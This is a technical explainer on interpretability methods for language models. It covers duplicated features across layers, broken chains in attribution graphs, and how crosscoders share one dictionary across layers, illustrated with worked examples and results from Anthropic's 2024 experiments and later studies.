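Results from Csordás and colleagues suggest that models have more layers than they need. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a shallower 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. They also skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs considerably, but skipping one in the second half had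 only a weak effect, even though those layers were about as important for predicting the next token. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so the measure should have detected even an occasional dependence.

Cross-layer superposition requires layers that depend little on each other, but this independence doesn't show that the layers are writing the same concept, since they could be writing different ones. The result is also consistent with amplification. If ten layers each strengthen a vector that an early layer wrote, skipping one of them changes the vector only slightly, and the other nine produce nearly the same output as before.

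Lindsey and colleagues point out that when a feature forms gradually, one layer may have produced it and the next may have amplified it. The term "cross-layer superposition" can blur the difference between amplifying a feature and building it jointly across layers. Lawson and colleagues define it as a few features, active at the same time in several layers, encoding one concept, which would also fit an amplified concept. Demou and colleagues list features that persist in the residual stream separately from those that parallel MLPs build together.

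In a graph built from per-layer transcoders, amplification should appear as a chain of duplicates with strong edges from copy to copy, because an amplifying feature gets its input from earlier copies of the concept. If several layers compute the concept jointly, the duplicates should sit side by side with weak edges or none between them, because they get their input from the same earlier features. Interventions on the model are needed to show that it works the way the graph suggests.

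### Counting nodes and arrows

Lindsey and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how duplicates complicate a graph. Features 1 and 2 are present in the residual stream from layer L onwards. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, which is active when features 1 and 2 are both active. All three features are still present at layer L+4.

With a separate SAE at each of the five layers, features 1 and 2 have five nodes each and feature 3 has three, at L+2, L+3 and L+4, which makes 13 nodes. The graph has 14 arrows. Ten of them connect a feature to itself one layer later (four for feature 1, four for feature 2 and two for feature 3), and only show that the feature is still there. The other four show the actual computation. They run from features 1 and 2 to feature 3, two at each of the two layers that compute it.

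If one feature could cover all the layers, the graph would need only three nodes, with arrows from features 1 and 2 to feature 3.

Per-layer transcoders fall in between. If the MLP in layer L writes features 1 and 2 and no later layer amplifies them, each has one node, because carrying a feature forward in the residual stream adds nothing to an MLP's output. Feature 3 has two nodes because two MLPs write it, and each node has an arrow from feature 1 and another from feature 2.

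| Dictionaries | Nodes | Arrows between copies of a feature | Arrows that compute feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the residual stream | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Per-layer transcoders, no amplification | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Features shared across layers | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the reduction in this example therefore comes from leaving out features that the stream merely carries, which per-layer transcoders already do. Shared features remove only one more node and two more arrows.

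If every layer amplified all the features present, the transcoder graph would also have 13 nodes, and it would have more arrows than the SAE graph. In the SAE graph, the stream at one layer contains everything the next layer reads, so arrows only need to connect neighbouring layers. In a transcoder graph, each copy adds its own vector to the stream and can directly affect every later copy. A feature with n copies can therefore have up to n(n − 1)/2 arrows among them, which is 10 for five copies and 21 for seven. How much shared features simplify a transcoder graph depends on how much the model amplifies features and how often its layers compute a concept jointly.

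### Broken chains

A long chain can also break if the feature is missing at just one layer. A researcher usually traces a graph backwards from the model's output, and each step needs a feature to continue from. Suppose the SAEs have a chess feature at every layer from 5 to 20 except layer 12. The chess feature at layer 13 then gets its input from an error node, and the trace stops there, even though the vector was still in the residual stream at layer 12. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking.

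The risk rises quickly with length. If each dictionary has the needed feature with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of seven is complete is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

A chain of seven features is realistic, since Ameisen and colleagues found one in a graph built from per-layer transcoders. A chain of three would be complete 73% of the time. Each feature would need a probability of about 0.985 for a chain of seven to be complete 90% of the time.

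The 0.48 is probably too low because it assumes that each layer's dictionary misses concepts independently. Dictionaries tend to lack features for rare concepts, and a concept that is rare in the training text is rare for every layer's dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a dictionary of 13 million features for a Claude model. It had some features for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model could also answer questions about street intersections there. Chris Olah, who wrote that part of the update, estimates that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary found. When most misses are of concepts that every layer's dictionary lacks, the chains for common concepts are more often complete. If the misses coincided perfectly, the chance of a complete chain of seven would be 0.9.

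But 0.9 may be too high for any one feature, because a feature can exist in the dictionary and still be inactive where its concept is present. Another study in the same update tested this for features from Claude 3 Sonnet. A newer Claude model rated how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, and the researchers checked whether the feature they associated with that concept was active anywhere in the highly rated ones. For the three concepts with enough data (brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions), the feature was inactive in most of the highly rated snippets. For example, a snippet about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue got the top rating for brain science, but the brain science feature was inactive throughout.

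Other features often covered part of the gap. For example, one was active near the word "brain" in places where the brain science feature wasn't. A trace can therefore sometimes continue through a related feature when a link is missing, but the chain then contains features with different meanings, which makes it harder to recognise as one concept. The study covered features from one layer at a time, so it can't show how often a whole chain breaks.

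A missing feature breaks the chain in an SAE graph that has arrows only between neighbouring layers, but in a transcoder graph a later feature can still have a direct edge from an earlier copy. If each layer amplifies a vector by 4.5%, the latest copy supplies only about 4% of what the next layer reads, so missing it loses little. The gap matters much more if the missing feature rewrote the concept in a new direction and later layers read only that direction. The graph then attributes the feature's input to later layers to an error node, and edges from earlier copies can't replace it.

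### Grouping duplicates after training

Lindsey and colleagues think researchers could, in theory, keep the separate dictionaries and merge the duplicates afterwards, for instance by clustering features that are active on the same inputs. They expect this to be difficult in practice, particularly because SAE training is partly random. The SAEs for neighbouring layers are trained separately and may divide a concept differently. If one feature corresponds to two narrower ones in the next layer, clustering has to either merge all three or leave some of them separate.

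Clustering can also group features that have little in common. Suppose it links every pair of features in neighbouring layers whose activities have a correlation of at least 0.95, the strict threshold from the GPT-2 small study. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees. Five such steps can add up to 91 degrees, so the first and last features in a group could be uncorrelated even if every link meets the threshold. Requiring all members of a group to be similar to each other would prevent this, but it would also split up concepts that change gradually. Clustering also can't fill the gap in a chain where a layer's dictionary never learned the feature.

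Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into supernodes, both across layers and within one layer. In the graph for the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt and all three affect the same later nodes. The Michael Jordan supernode in another graph is looser. It contains features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

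The researchers also tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder vectors or nodes with similar connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. The right grouping depends on the prompt and on what the researcher wants to explain. For example, the three "digital" features are interchangeable when only the word's first letter matters, but they might not be if its context also mattered.

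Calculating the edges between groups by adding up all the edges into each group would give too much weight to features that mostly repeat the others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each feature by the share of its input that comes from outside its group. Suppose a group consists of seven copies of one concept. If the first copy gets all its input from outside the group and the others get 90% of theirs from within it, the first has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 0.1.

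Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, since a different part of the same group may be active on each one. Even their graphs built from cross-layer transcoders, whose features span layers, needed some of these groups, called supernodes. This is partly because dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones. The researchers looked for a general feature for saying "during" by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with that word, but they found no feature that was active on all twelve.

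One advantage of grouping features afterwards is that a researcher can reopen a group and see which layers contributed and in what order. Crosscoders lose this ability because they do the grouping during training, so one feature stands for the concept in every layer it covers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from what happens in the model.

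## How does a crosscoder give several layers one shared set of features?

A crosscoder is one dictionary of features that covers several layers of a model. Each feature has a single activation on a given token, and the crosscoder uses that number to reconstruct all of those layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024 in a research note they call preliminary.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

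For one token, let a_1, a_2 and so on up to a_L be the model's activation vectors at the L layers the crosscoder covers. The encoder turns them into one list of activities:

f = ReLU(W_enc,1 a_1 + W_enc,2 a_2 + … + W_enc,L a_L + b_enc)

The list f has one entry per feature, and the vector b_enc has one bias per feature. Each layer l has its own encoder matrix W_enc,l, and row i of that matrix is feature i's encoder direction for that layer. For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of this direction with the activations at each layer, adds up the results across layers, adds the bias, and applies ReLU once to the total. For example, if a feature's bias is −1 and two layers contribute 0.6 each, the total is 0.2 and the feature is active, although either layer alone would have left it at zero.

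Each layer also has its own decoder:

â_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

Here â_l is the reconstruction of a_l, and b_dec,l is a vector that the decoder adds on every token. Column i of W_dec,l, written d_i,l, is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = Σ_l ‖a_l − â_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i × (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖ + … + ‖d_i,L‖)

The first term adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all the layers. The second, the sparsity penalty, multiplies each feature's activity f_i by the total norm (length) of its decoder vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the norms, training could lower the penalty just by halving every activity and doubling every decoder vector, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

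Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before training so that all layers count about equally. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream grows so much that, without rescaling, an error of the same relative size would count about 24 times as much at layer 41 as at layer 5.

A crosscoder gives each feature a separate decoder vector at every layer, so it can follow a concept through feature drift, where the concept's direction changes from layer to layer. A feature counts as the same at two layers if it is active on the same tokens, even if its directions there differ. The shared dictionaries of Yun and colleagues and of Lawson and colleagues do nearly the reverse, giving each feature one direction for all layers but a separate activation at each.

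Using a single activity for all layers also restricts what a feature can represent. If a feature's decoder vector has norm 1 at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 10, the feature is half as strong at layer 10 as at layer 5 on every token. But a model might keep a concept until layer 10 on some tokens and delete it at layer 7 on others. One feature can't fit both cases, so the crosscoder either has some reconstruction error or learns a second feature.

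Demou and colleagues point out that a crosscoder has as many weights as L separate SAEs that each have as many features as it does. For example, the crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) covers 17 places in a small language model, before and after its attention and MLP layers. Each of its 1,536 features has 17 encoder vectors and 17 decoder vectors. Sharing features therefore doesn't reduce the number of weights per feature, and any saving has to come from needing fewer features overall.

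### One token through two layers

This example uses a crosscoder for two layers with two dimensions each. It has two features, and all its biases are zero. Feature A stands for chess, which the model represents in a different direction at each layer. Feature B stands for questions, which the model represents only at layer 2.

| Feature | Encoder, layer 1 | Encoder, layer 2 | Decoder, layer 1 | Decoder, layer 2 |
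|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chess) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B (questions) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Suppose a token has the activations a_1 = (2, 0) and a_2 = (1, 2.4). The encoder computes

activity of A = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2

activity of B = 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

and the decoders return

â_1 = 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (2.2, 0)

â_2 = 2.2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 2.2)

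Chess has strength 2 at layer 1 and 2.4 at layer 2, but feature A has only one activity for both layers, so the crosscoder reconstructs the strength as 2.2 at each. The squared error is 0.04 per layer, or 0.08 in total. The decoder norms add up to 2 for A and 1 for B. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2.2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.54, and the loss is 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62.

Two separate SAEs would need three features: chess at layer 1 with activity 2, chess at layer 2 with activity 2.4, and questions with activity 1. They could reconstruct both layers perfectly, and their penalty would also be 0.1 × (2 + 2.4 + 1) = 0.54. The crosscoder therefore has a slightly higher loss on this token, but it leaves room in the dictionary for another concept.

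### Two ways to penalise decoder norms

The penalty in the loss above adds up a feature's decoder norms over the layers. Lindsey and colleagues also consider joining the decoder vectors end to end and taking the norm of the one long vector. For a feature that writes with norm 1 to each of four layers, the two versions give

norms added: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

vectors joined: √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

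Four separate features, each writing to one layer with norm 1, have a total penalty of 4 under either version. Joining the vectors therefore makes the penalty smaller for one shared feature than for separate ones, and the difference grows with the number of layers. Over 18 layers, the penalty is about 4.2 for the shared feature and 18 for the separate ones.

The discount reverses the result of the two-layer example. Feature A's share of the penalty falls from 0.44 to about 0.31, which lowers the crosscoder's loss to 0.49, while the loss for the separate SAEs stays at 0.54.

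Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of the per-layer decoder norms in all their 2024 experiments, partly to make the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. A crosscoder built by combining separate SAEs, with each feature reading and writing a single layer, has a loss exactly equal to the sum of the SAEs' losses. If the loss instead used the norm of the joined decoder vectors, a crosscoder could get a lower loss than the SAEs just by spreading its features over many layers, even if it described no layer any better.

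Their other reason was that adding the norms helps to reveal features specific to one layer. Suppose a feature has activity 1 and writes to layer 5 with a decoder vector of norm 1. The concept is still present at layer 6, with a strength of 0.04. If the feature doesn't write to layer 6, the squared error rises by 0.04² = 0.0016. With λ at 0.1, writing there adds 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the penalty if the norms are added, so training removes the layer 6 vector. If the penalty instead uses the norm of the joined vectors, writing there adds only about 0.00008, so training keeps the vector. Adding the norms therefore pushes small decoder vectors to zero.

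The sparsity penalty can hide the fact that a feature is shared. An example comes from comparing models, since the crosscoder equations also work when the activations come from different models instead of different layers. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. With a penalty that adds up the decoder norms, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of these were at least partly artefacts. The original model also contained the concept, but either the penalty had shrunk the feature's decoder vector there to zero or other features had reconstructed the concept. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the same equations to compare models of different designs.

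The same arithmetic applies to layers, although Minder and colleagues didn't test it on them. If a crosscoder's penalty adds the norms and a feature writes to only a few layers, the concept may still be present in others, either too weakly to outweigh the penalty or represented by another feature. Such a crosscoder could understate how many layers a concept persists through.

Adding the norms doesn't reward sharing, as the equal penalties in the two-layer example show. The pressure to share comes from the limited size of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this for two models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of a feature for one model, but it also reduces the error in both. If a feature reduces the error by more than its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. A dictionary with too few features for all the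 concepts therefore fills up with shared features first.

The remaining features have to cover more to be worth including. In the Claude models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the higher activity using artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. Layer-specific features might become harder to interpret for the same reason.

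According to Lindsey and colleagues, joining the vectors gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model. They suggest this method for work that doesn't need layer-specific features or a comparison with separate SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues later used the norm of the joined vectors in the penalty for their cross-layer transcoders.

Some newer crosscoders, including those of Demou and colleagues, have no penalty on the norms. They use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activities in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. If it allows an average of 64 features per token, a batch of 1,000 tokens keeps 64,000 activities, and some tokens can use more than others. Each activity counts once toward that total, however many layers the feature writes to, so BatchTopK favours features that several layers share. Minder and colleagues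 give an example with two models, in which training favours a feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because the first reduces the total loss by 1.2.

In their tests, BatchTopK nearly eliminated the false chat-only features. They multiplied each activation by the sum of the feature's decoder norms before ranking it. Using the norm of the joined decoder vectors instead did not find more features that were truly specific to the chat model.

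### Which layers a feature can read and write

In the basic crosscoder, every feature can read from and write to all the layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal, because a feature can use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one. Other versions restrict this by fixing some of the encoder and decoder vectors at zero. SAEs and transcoders are special cases of the same design:

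| Dictionary | Each feature reads from | Each feature writes to |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | one layer | the same layer |
| Acausal crosscoder | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Per-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | the input of one MLP layer | that MLP layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

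With only one layer, each sum over layers in the crosscoder equations has a single term, so the crosscoder becomes an ordinary SAE with its penalty weighted by decoder norm. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, which can range from one layer (giving separate SAEs) to all the layers (giving the full acausal crosscoder).

A weakly causal feature reconstructs the layer it reads and later layers. In an 18-layer model, a weakly causal feature that reads layer 5 has one encoder vector and 14 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 5 to 18. A strictly causal feature writes only to activations that the model computes after the ones the feature reads. Features in a cross-layer transcoder are strictly causal even when they read and write at the same layer, because the MLP computes its output from the residual stream that the features read.

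The terms vary between papers. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reads only from layers up to the one it writes to. This definition covers both weakly and strictly causal crosscoders.

Acausal crosscoders are useful for describing what a model represents, but they don't suit circuit analysis. Suppose layer 2 in the two-layer example deletes chess, so that a_2 is (1, 0) instead of (1, 2.4). Feature A's activity falls from 2.2 to 1, and the reconstruction of layer 1 falls from (2.2, 0) to (1, 0). The real activation at layer 1 is still (2, 0), since the model computed it before layer 2. An arrow in a circuit graph should run from cause to effect, but here a change at layer 2 alters the description of layer 1.

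With more layers, such a graph could also contain loops. A feature that reads layers 5 and 20 could seem to affect a feature at layer 10, which affects layer 20 and therefore the first feature. Researchers also couldn't run the model with the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the model's own activations, because reconstructing layer 5 would require the activations at layer 20, which the model can't compute until it has passed layer 5.

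A feature that reads from a single layer has a definite place in the order of computation. Suppose feature j in a weakly causal crosscoder reads layer 1 and writes to every layer from there on, and feature i reads layer 10. The contribution of j to i follows the transcoder formula, using j's decoder vector at layer 10. A researcher tracing the graph backwards from feature i can go straight from layer 10 to layer 1, instead of through a copy at every layer in between. Reading from one layer also avoids double counting, because a feature that read layers 1 to 10 would pick up a persistent vector ten times.

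Lindsey and colleagues found both weakly and strictly causal crosscoders helpful for simplifying circuit graphs, but they did not settle how to check that the simplified graphs are faithful to the model. A strictly causal feature has to predict what the model computes next, so it can replace part of an MLP, whereas a weakly causal feature only reconstructs the activations already present at the layer it reads, as an SAE feature does.

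Strictly causal crosscoders can't capture what attention layers compute, because each feature reads only one token position and attention brings in information from others. Lindsey and colleagues suggested three ways around this:

- use strictly causal features for the MLPs and treat attention as linear, by holding its pattern fixed for each prompt
- combine strictly causal features for the MLP outputs with weakly causal features for the attention outputs
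- develop an interpretable replacement for the attention layers themselves

Ameisen and colleagues took the first approach when they built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders.

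## What did Anthropic's 2024 experiments show about features across layers?

Before crosscoders were used to trace circuits, Lindsey and colleagues ran experiments to find out how much structure a model's layers share, and what features look like when one dictionary covers many layers. They published the results in an October 2024 note and asked readers to treat them like results presented at a lab meeting, less rigorous than a full paper. Most of the experiments use the residual stream, so the features they find include both concepts that the stream only carries forward and concepts that later layers write again.

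### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

In the main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder, whose features can read from and write to every layer, on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model. They compared it with a separate SAE for each layer, trained with the same sparsity penalty. For each of several compute budgets, they tried different dictionary sizes and training lengths and kept the best combination.

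Each crosscoder feature has vectors for all 18 layers, so it takes more compute to train than an SAE feature. Training a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 in total. To use compute as efficiently as the SAEs, the crosscoder has to match their performance with one eighteenth as many features.

The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs when both had the same total number of features, but the SAEs did better when both used the same compute. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues also compared the two methods' reconstruction error relative to the number of features active on a token across the whole model, which they counted for the SAEs by adding up the L0 of all 18. The crosscoder was far better by this measure because it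 described the model's activity with many fewer active features.

To see how all of these results can be true together, suppose a concept is present in 10 of the 18 layers, with strength 1 in each.

| | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the concept | 10 | 1 |
| Encoder and decoder vectors to train | 20 | 36 |
| Sparsity penalty, as a multiple of λ | 10 | 10 |
| Active features when the concept is present | 10 | 1 |

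The crosscoder uses one feature instead of ten, which leaves nine dictionary entries for other concepts and lowers its loss when the dictionaries are the same size. But it takes more compute to train because it has 36 vectors instead of 20, including 16 for layers where the concept is absent. The penalty is the same for both because it sums the decoder norms over the layers. Having one active feature instead of ten therefore doesn't lower the loss by itself, but it does lower L0.

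The comparison at equal dictionary size is the evidence that layers share structure, while the compute result concerns how much compute it takes to find that structure. If the layers had nothing in common, each crosscoder feature would be useful at only one layer, and the crosscoder would have little advantage over SAEs with the same total number of features. Because the crosscoder had lower loss, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that much of the structure is redundant, meaning that activity at one layer is linearly correlated with activity at others.

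The compute figure also gives a rough estimate of how much the features are shared. If both methods trained on the same amount of text, a crosscoder with a ninth as many features as the SAEs would use twice their compute, since 18 / 9 = 2. Each crosscoder feature would then replace about nine SAE features. The true number could be quite different, because the researchers chose the length of training separately for each method.

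The number of active features matters most for circuit graphs, where each active feature is a node. But this comparison probably overstates how much sharing features across layers would shrink a graph built from transcoders, because such a graph doesn't repeat a concept at layers where the residual stream only carries it forward. L0 also counts a crosscoder feature once even if it represents somewhat different things at different layers, so the reduction depends on whether each feature really is one concept.

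### How widely features spread

To see which layers a feature covers, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features, scaling each feature's largest norm to 1. Most features peak at one layer and weaken on both sides of it. Sometimes the drop is sudden, so the feature is confined to a few layers. More often it is gradual, and many features keep a substantial norm at most or even all of the layers. (Demou and colleagues later found that a feature's activity can depend on far fewer layers than its decoder norms suggest.)

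A concept's decoder norm can fall gradually after its peak even if no later layer removes or changes the concept's vector. The crosscoder trains on normalised activations, so the norm measures the vector's size relative to the whole residual stream, which grows across layers.

The gradual rise before the peak is more informative, because a concept's share of a growing residual stream can only increase if some layer adds to it. Both cross-layer superposition and amplification would produce this rise, so it doesn't prove superposition. Lindsey and colleagues think circuit analysis would be the best way to distinguish the two.

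The rise could also come from averaging. A crosscoder feature has the same decoder vectors on every token. Suppose a concept appears suddenly at layer 5 on half of its tokens and at layer 9 on the other half. The best-fitting decoder norm at layers 5 to 8 is then about half the norm at layer 9, so the norm rises in steps even though the concept appears suddenly on every token. Lawson and colleagues found a similar difference between pooled and single-token activity in their multi-layer SAEs.

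Lindsey and colleagues hoped that windowed crosscoders, whose features cover only K neighbouring layers, would keep most of the benefit with fewer vectors per feature. A feature with a 6-layer window needs a third as many vectors as one that covers 18 layers. This design would work well if most features spanned only a few layers. If they typically spanned about four, for example, the loss should fall quickly as the window grows to roughly that size and then level off.

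The loss changed almost linearly as the window size K increased from 1 (separate SAEs) to 18 (the full crosscoder), with no obvious best choice. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that used the same compute. This fits the decoder norms, which also show features spanning many different numbers of layers. There is therefore no natural block size for dividing up a model's layers.

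Lindsey and colleagues also compared layers across models of different sizes. They trained one acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models, so every feature had 30 decoder norms. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each feature's list of norms as a sum of four shared patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models.

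In this rough summary, the early layers of a small model share more features with the early layers of a large one than with its own later layers. The researchers suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. However, they chose the number of patterns themselves and describe the analysis as very preliminary.

### Feature drift

To measure feature drift, Lindsey and colleagues compared the directions of each feature's decoder vectors between layers. They picked out three examples to show the range:

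- a feature whose direction changes over about the same distance as its norm fades
- a feature whose direction stays fairly stable wherever its norm is substantial
- a feature that persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly

Anthropic also looked at 36 randomly chosen features. Most of their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. The amount of drift varied a lot between features.

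In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so even 0.3, the loose threshold that Cho and colleagues used, would be far above chance. The drift is the more important part of the result, because Lindsey and colleagues infer from it that the stream does not simply pass these features along.

A crosscoder can also show drift when it merges two concepts that occur on the same tokens. For example, early layers might represent an apostrophe and later layers a prediction that the next token is "s". If the two nearly always occur together, a crosscoder could represent both with one feature, and the change between them would look like a single concept changing direction. The decoder vectors alone can't distinguish these two cases.

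### What one MLP layer does to features

To study where new directions come from, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and the output that the MLP adds to it. The crosscoder computes its features from only the stream before the MLP, but uses them to reconstruct both. An ordinary transcoder reconstructs only the output, so it can't show which of its features were already in the input.

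The researchers measured how each feature's decoder norm was divided between the activations before the MLP and the MLP's output. If the output's share is close to 0, the feature is present only before the MLP. If it is close to 1, the feature appears only in the output, so the MLP has probably just computed it. The features fell into three clear groups, one near 0, one near 1, and a group of shared features in between.

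Researchers can trace the newly computed features back to their inputs with the same multiplication as in a transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues often found that the new feature was more abstract than its inputs. For example, one new feature was active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its inputs were features for individual words of this kind in specific contexts. They observed this pattern informally and did not count how often it holds.

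The shared features matter more for explaining duplicates, because the MLP reads a concept from the stream and writes the same concept back, which creates repeated features in a graph built from per-layer transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues took the features with between 30% and 70% of their norm in the MLP's output, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and compared their directions in the stream and in the output. The similarity was positive but low on average, and it varied widely.

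MLPs therefore seem to relay many features without changing what they mean, but along a new axis. The researchers suggest that this may be the cause of feature drift. Suppose the stream contains a chess vector of length 1, and an MLP that detects it adds a vector of length 0.5 in a perpendicular direction. The cosine between the old total and the new one is

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

If three MLPs in a row each add a vector of length 0.5 in a new perpendicular direction to a vector of length 1, the sum is 1.32 times as long as the original and has a cosine of about 0.76 with it, an angle of 41 degrees. The same additions can therefore amplify a concept and make its direction drift, because they don't line up with the existing vector.

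If an MLP relays features in this way, a single linear map from its input to its output should reproduce part of what it does. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, added such a map to its transcoders partly for this reason. The map can carry a concept from one direction to another, leaving the transcoder's features to represent what the MLP newly computes. Adding the map improved reconstruction at a given L0. This supports the relay explanation but doesn't confirm it, because some of the improvement may come from having more weights to train.

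### Features that read only one layer

Lindsey and colleagues also tested a weakly causal crosscoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later layers. This crosscoder needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times as large to reach the same loss as the acausal crosscoder.

One likely reason is that a feature reading layer 5 has to predict how strong its concept will be at layer 15, while an acausal feature can read layer 15 directly. If later layers amplify the concept on some tokens and delete it on others, the activity at layer 5 isn't enough for that prediction, and the dictionary needs more features to cover the difference.

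The weakly causal crosscoder's larger dictionary takes less compute to train than its size suggests. With features spread evenly over 18 layers, a weakly causal feature has one encoder vector and an average of 9.5 decoder vectors, or 10.5 in total, while an acausal feature has 36. About 3.4 weakly causal features take as much compute to train as one acausal feature, which nearly cancels the difference in dictionary size. This agrees with the researchers' measurements. For a given amount of compute, the weakly causal crosscoder did slightly better than the acausal one and slightly worse than separate SAEs.

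Most of the computation for a weakly causal feature goes into multiplying its decoder vectors by its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Lindsey and colleagues did not use code that skips multiplications by zero (sparse kernels), but they thought it might make weakly causal crosscoders more efficient than SAEs. McDougall and colleagues later used sparse kernels for dictionaries that span layers, and estimated that the computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

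For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders on the two smallest models. To save time, the researchers started training from features of existing single-layer dictionaries. At first they simply joined features from different layers, but they kept selecting features that represented roughly the same concept. They fixed this by going through the layers in order and, each time they picked a feature, excluding the later features whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector.

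This is useful outside evidence that separate dictionaries contain duplicates, because the researchers ran into the problem while trying to build something else. It doesn't show how common the duplicates are. McDougall and colleagues still list matching persistent features between neighbouring layers as an open problem, and suggest that dictionaries covering several layers could help.

The 2024 note also includes a brief first trial of cross-layer transcoders, whose decoder norms showed a mix of patterns across layers. A feature that writes to many layers is stronger evidence of computation in those layers here than in the other crosscoders, because an MLP's output doesn't include information that the residual stream only carries forward from earlier layers. If a feature helps to predict ten MLP outputs, those MLPs are probably writing something related to its concept, either by amplifying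 it or by computing it together. Lindsey and colleagues left any results on circuits for later work.

### Interpretability and outside tests

Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that crosscoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features, but they did not measure this systematically. They also had the impression that a crosscoder feature peaking at a particular layer resembles the features of an SAE trained on that layer.

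A test outside Anthropic gave a much worse result. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They counted about 200 interpretable features, compared with more than 3,000 for an SAE on a single layer. But a feature only had to exceed an activity of 15 in at least four retained contexts to be counted, so the number depends heavily on the scale of the activities.

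A crosscoder's activations may be on a different scale from an SAE's, because it adds up contributions from several layers and its decoder vectors can have different lengths. Shi and colleagues say a lower threshold might suit crosscoders better. They also had no official code to work from and warn that their version may not reflect what the method can do. The count is therefore weak evidence against the informal impression in the 2024 note.

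Demou and colleagues trained standard crosscoders on eight middle layers of four open models and compared them with single-layer SAEs. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations less well in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, they explained 78% of the variance, compared with 87% for the SAEs. The gap was smaller in Pythia-410M, where the crosscoders explained 98.6% and the SAEs 99.2%.

This result is consistent with the Anthropic experiment, where the lower loss came from a different comparison. Demou and colleagues gave the crosscoders and SAEs the same hyperparameters, with 16,384 features in each crosscoder. Eight SAEs of that size have 131,072 features in total and can use eight times as many on each token. By the accounting in the 2024 note, training them takes about as much compute as training one crosscoder, and Lindsey and colleagues also found that SAEs did better when compute was held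 equal.

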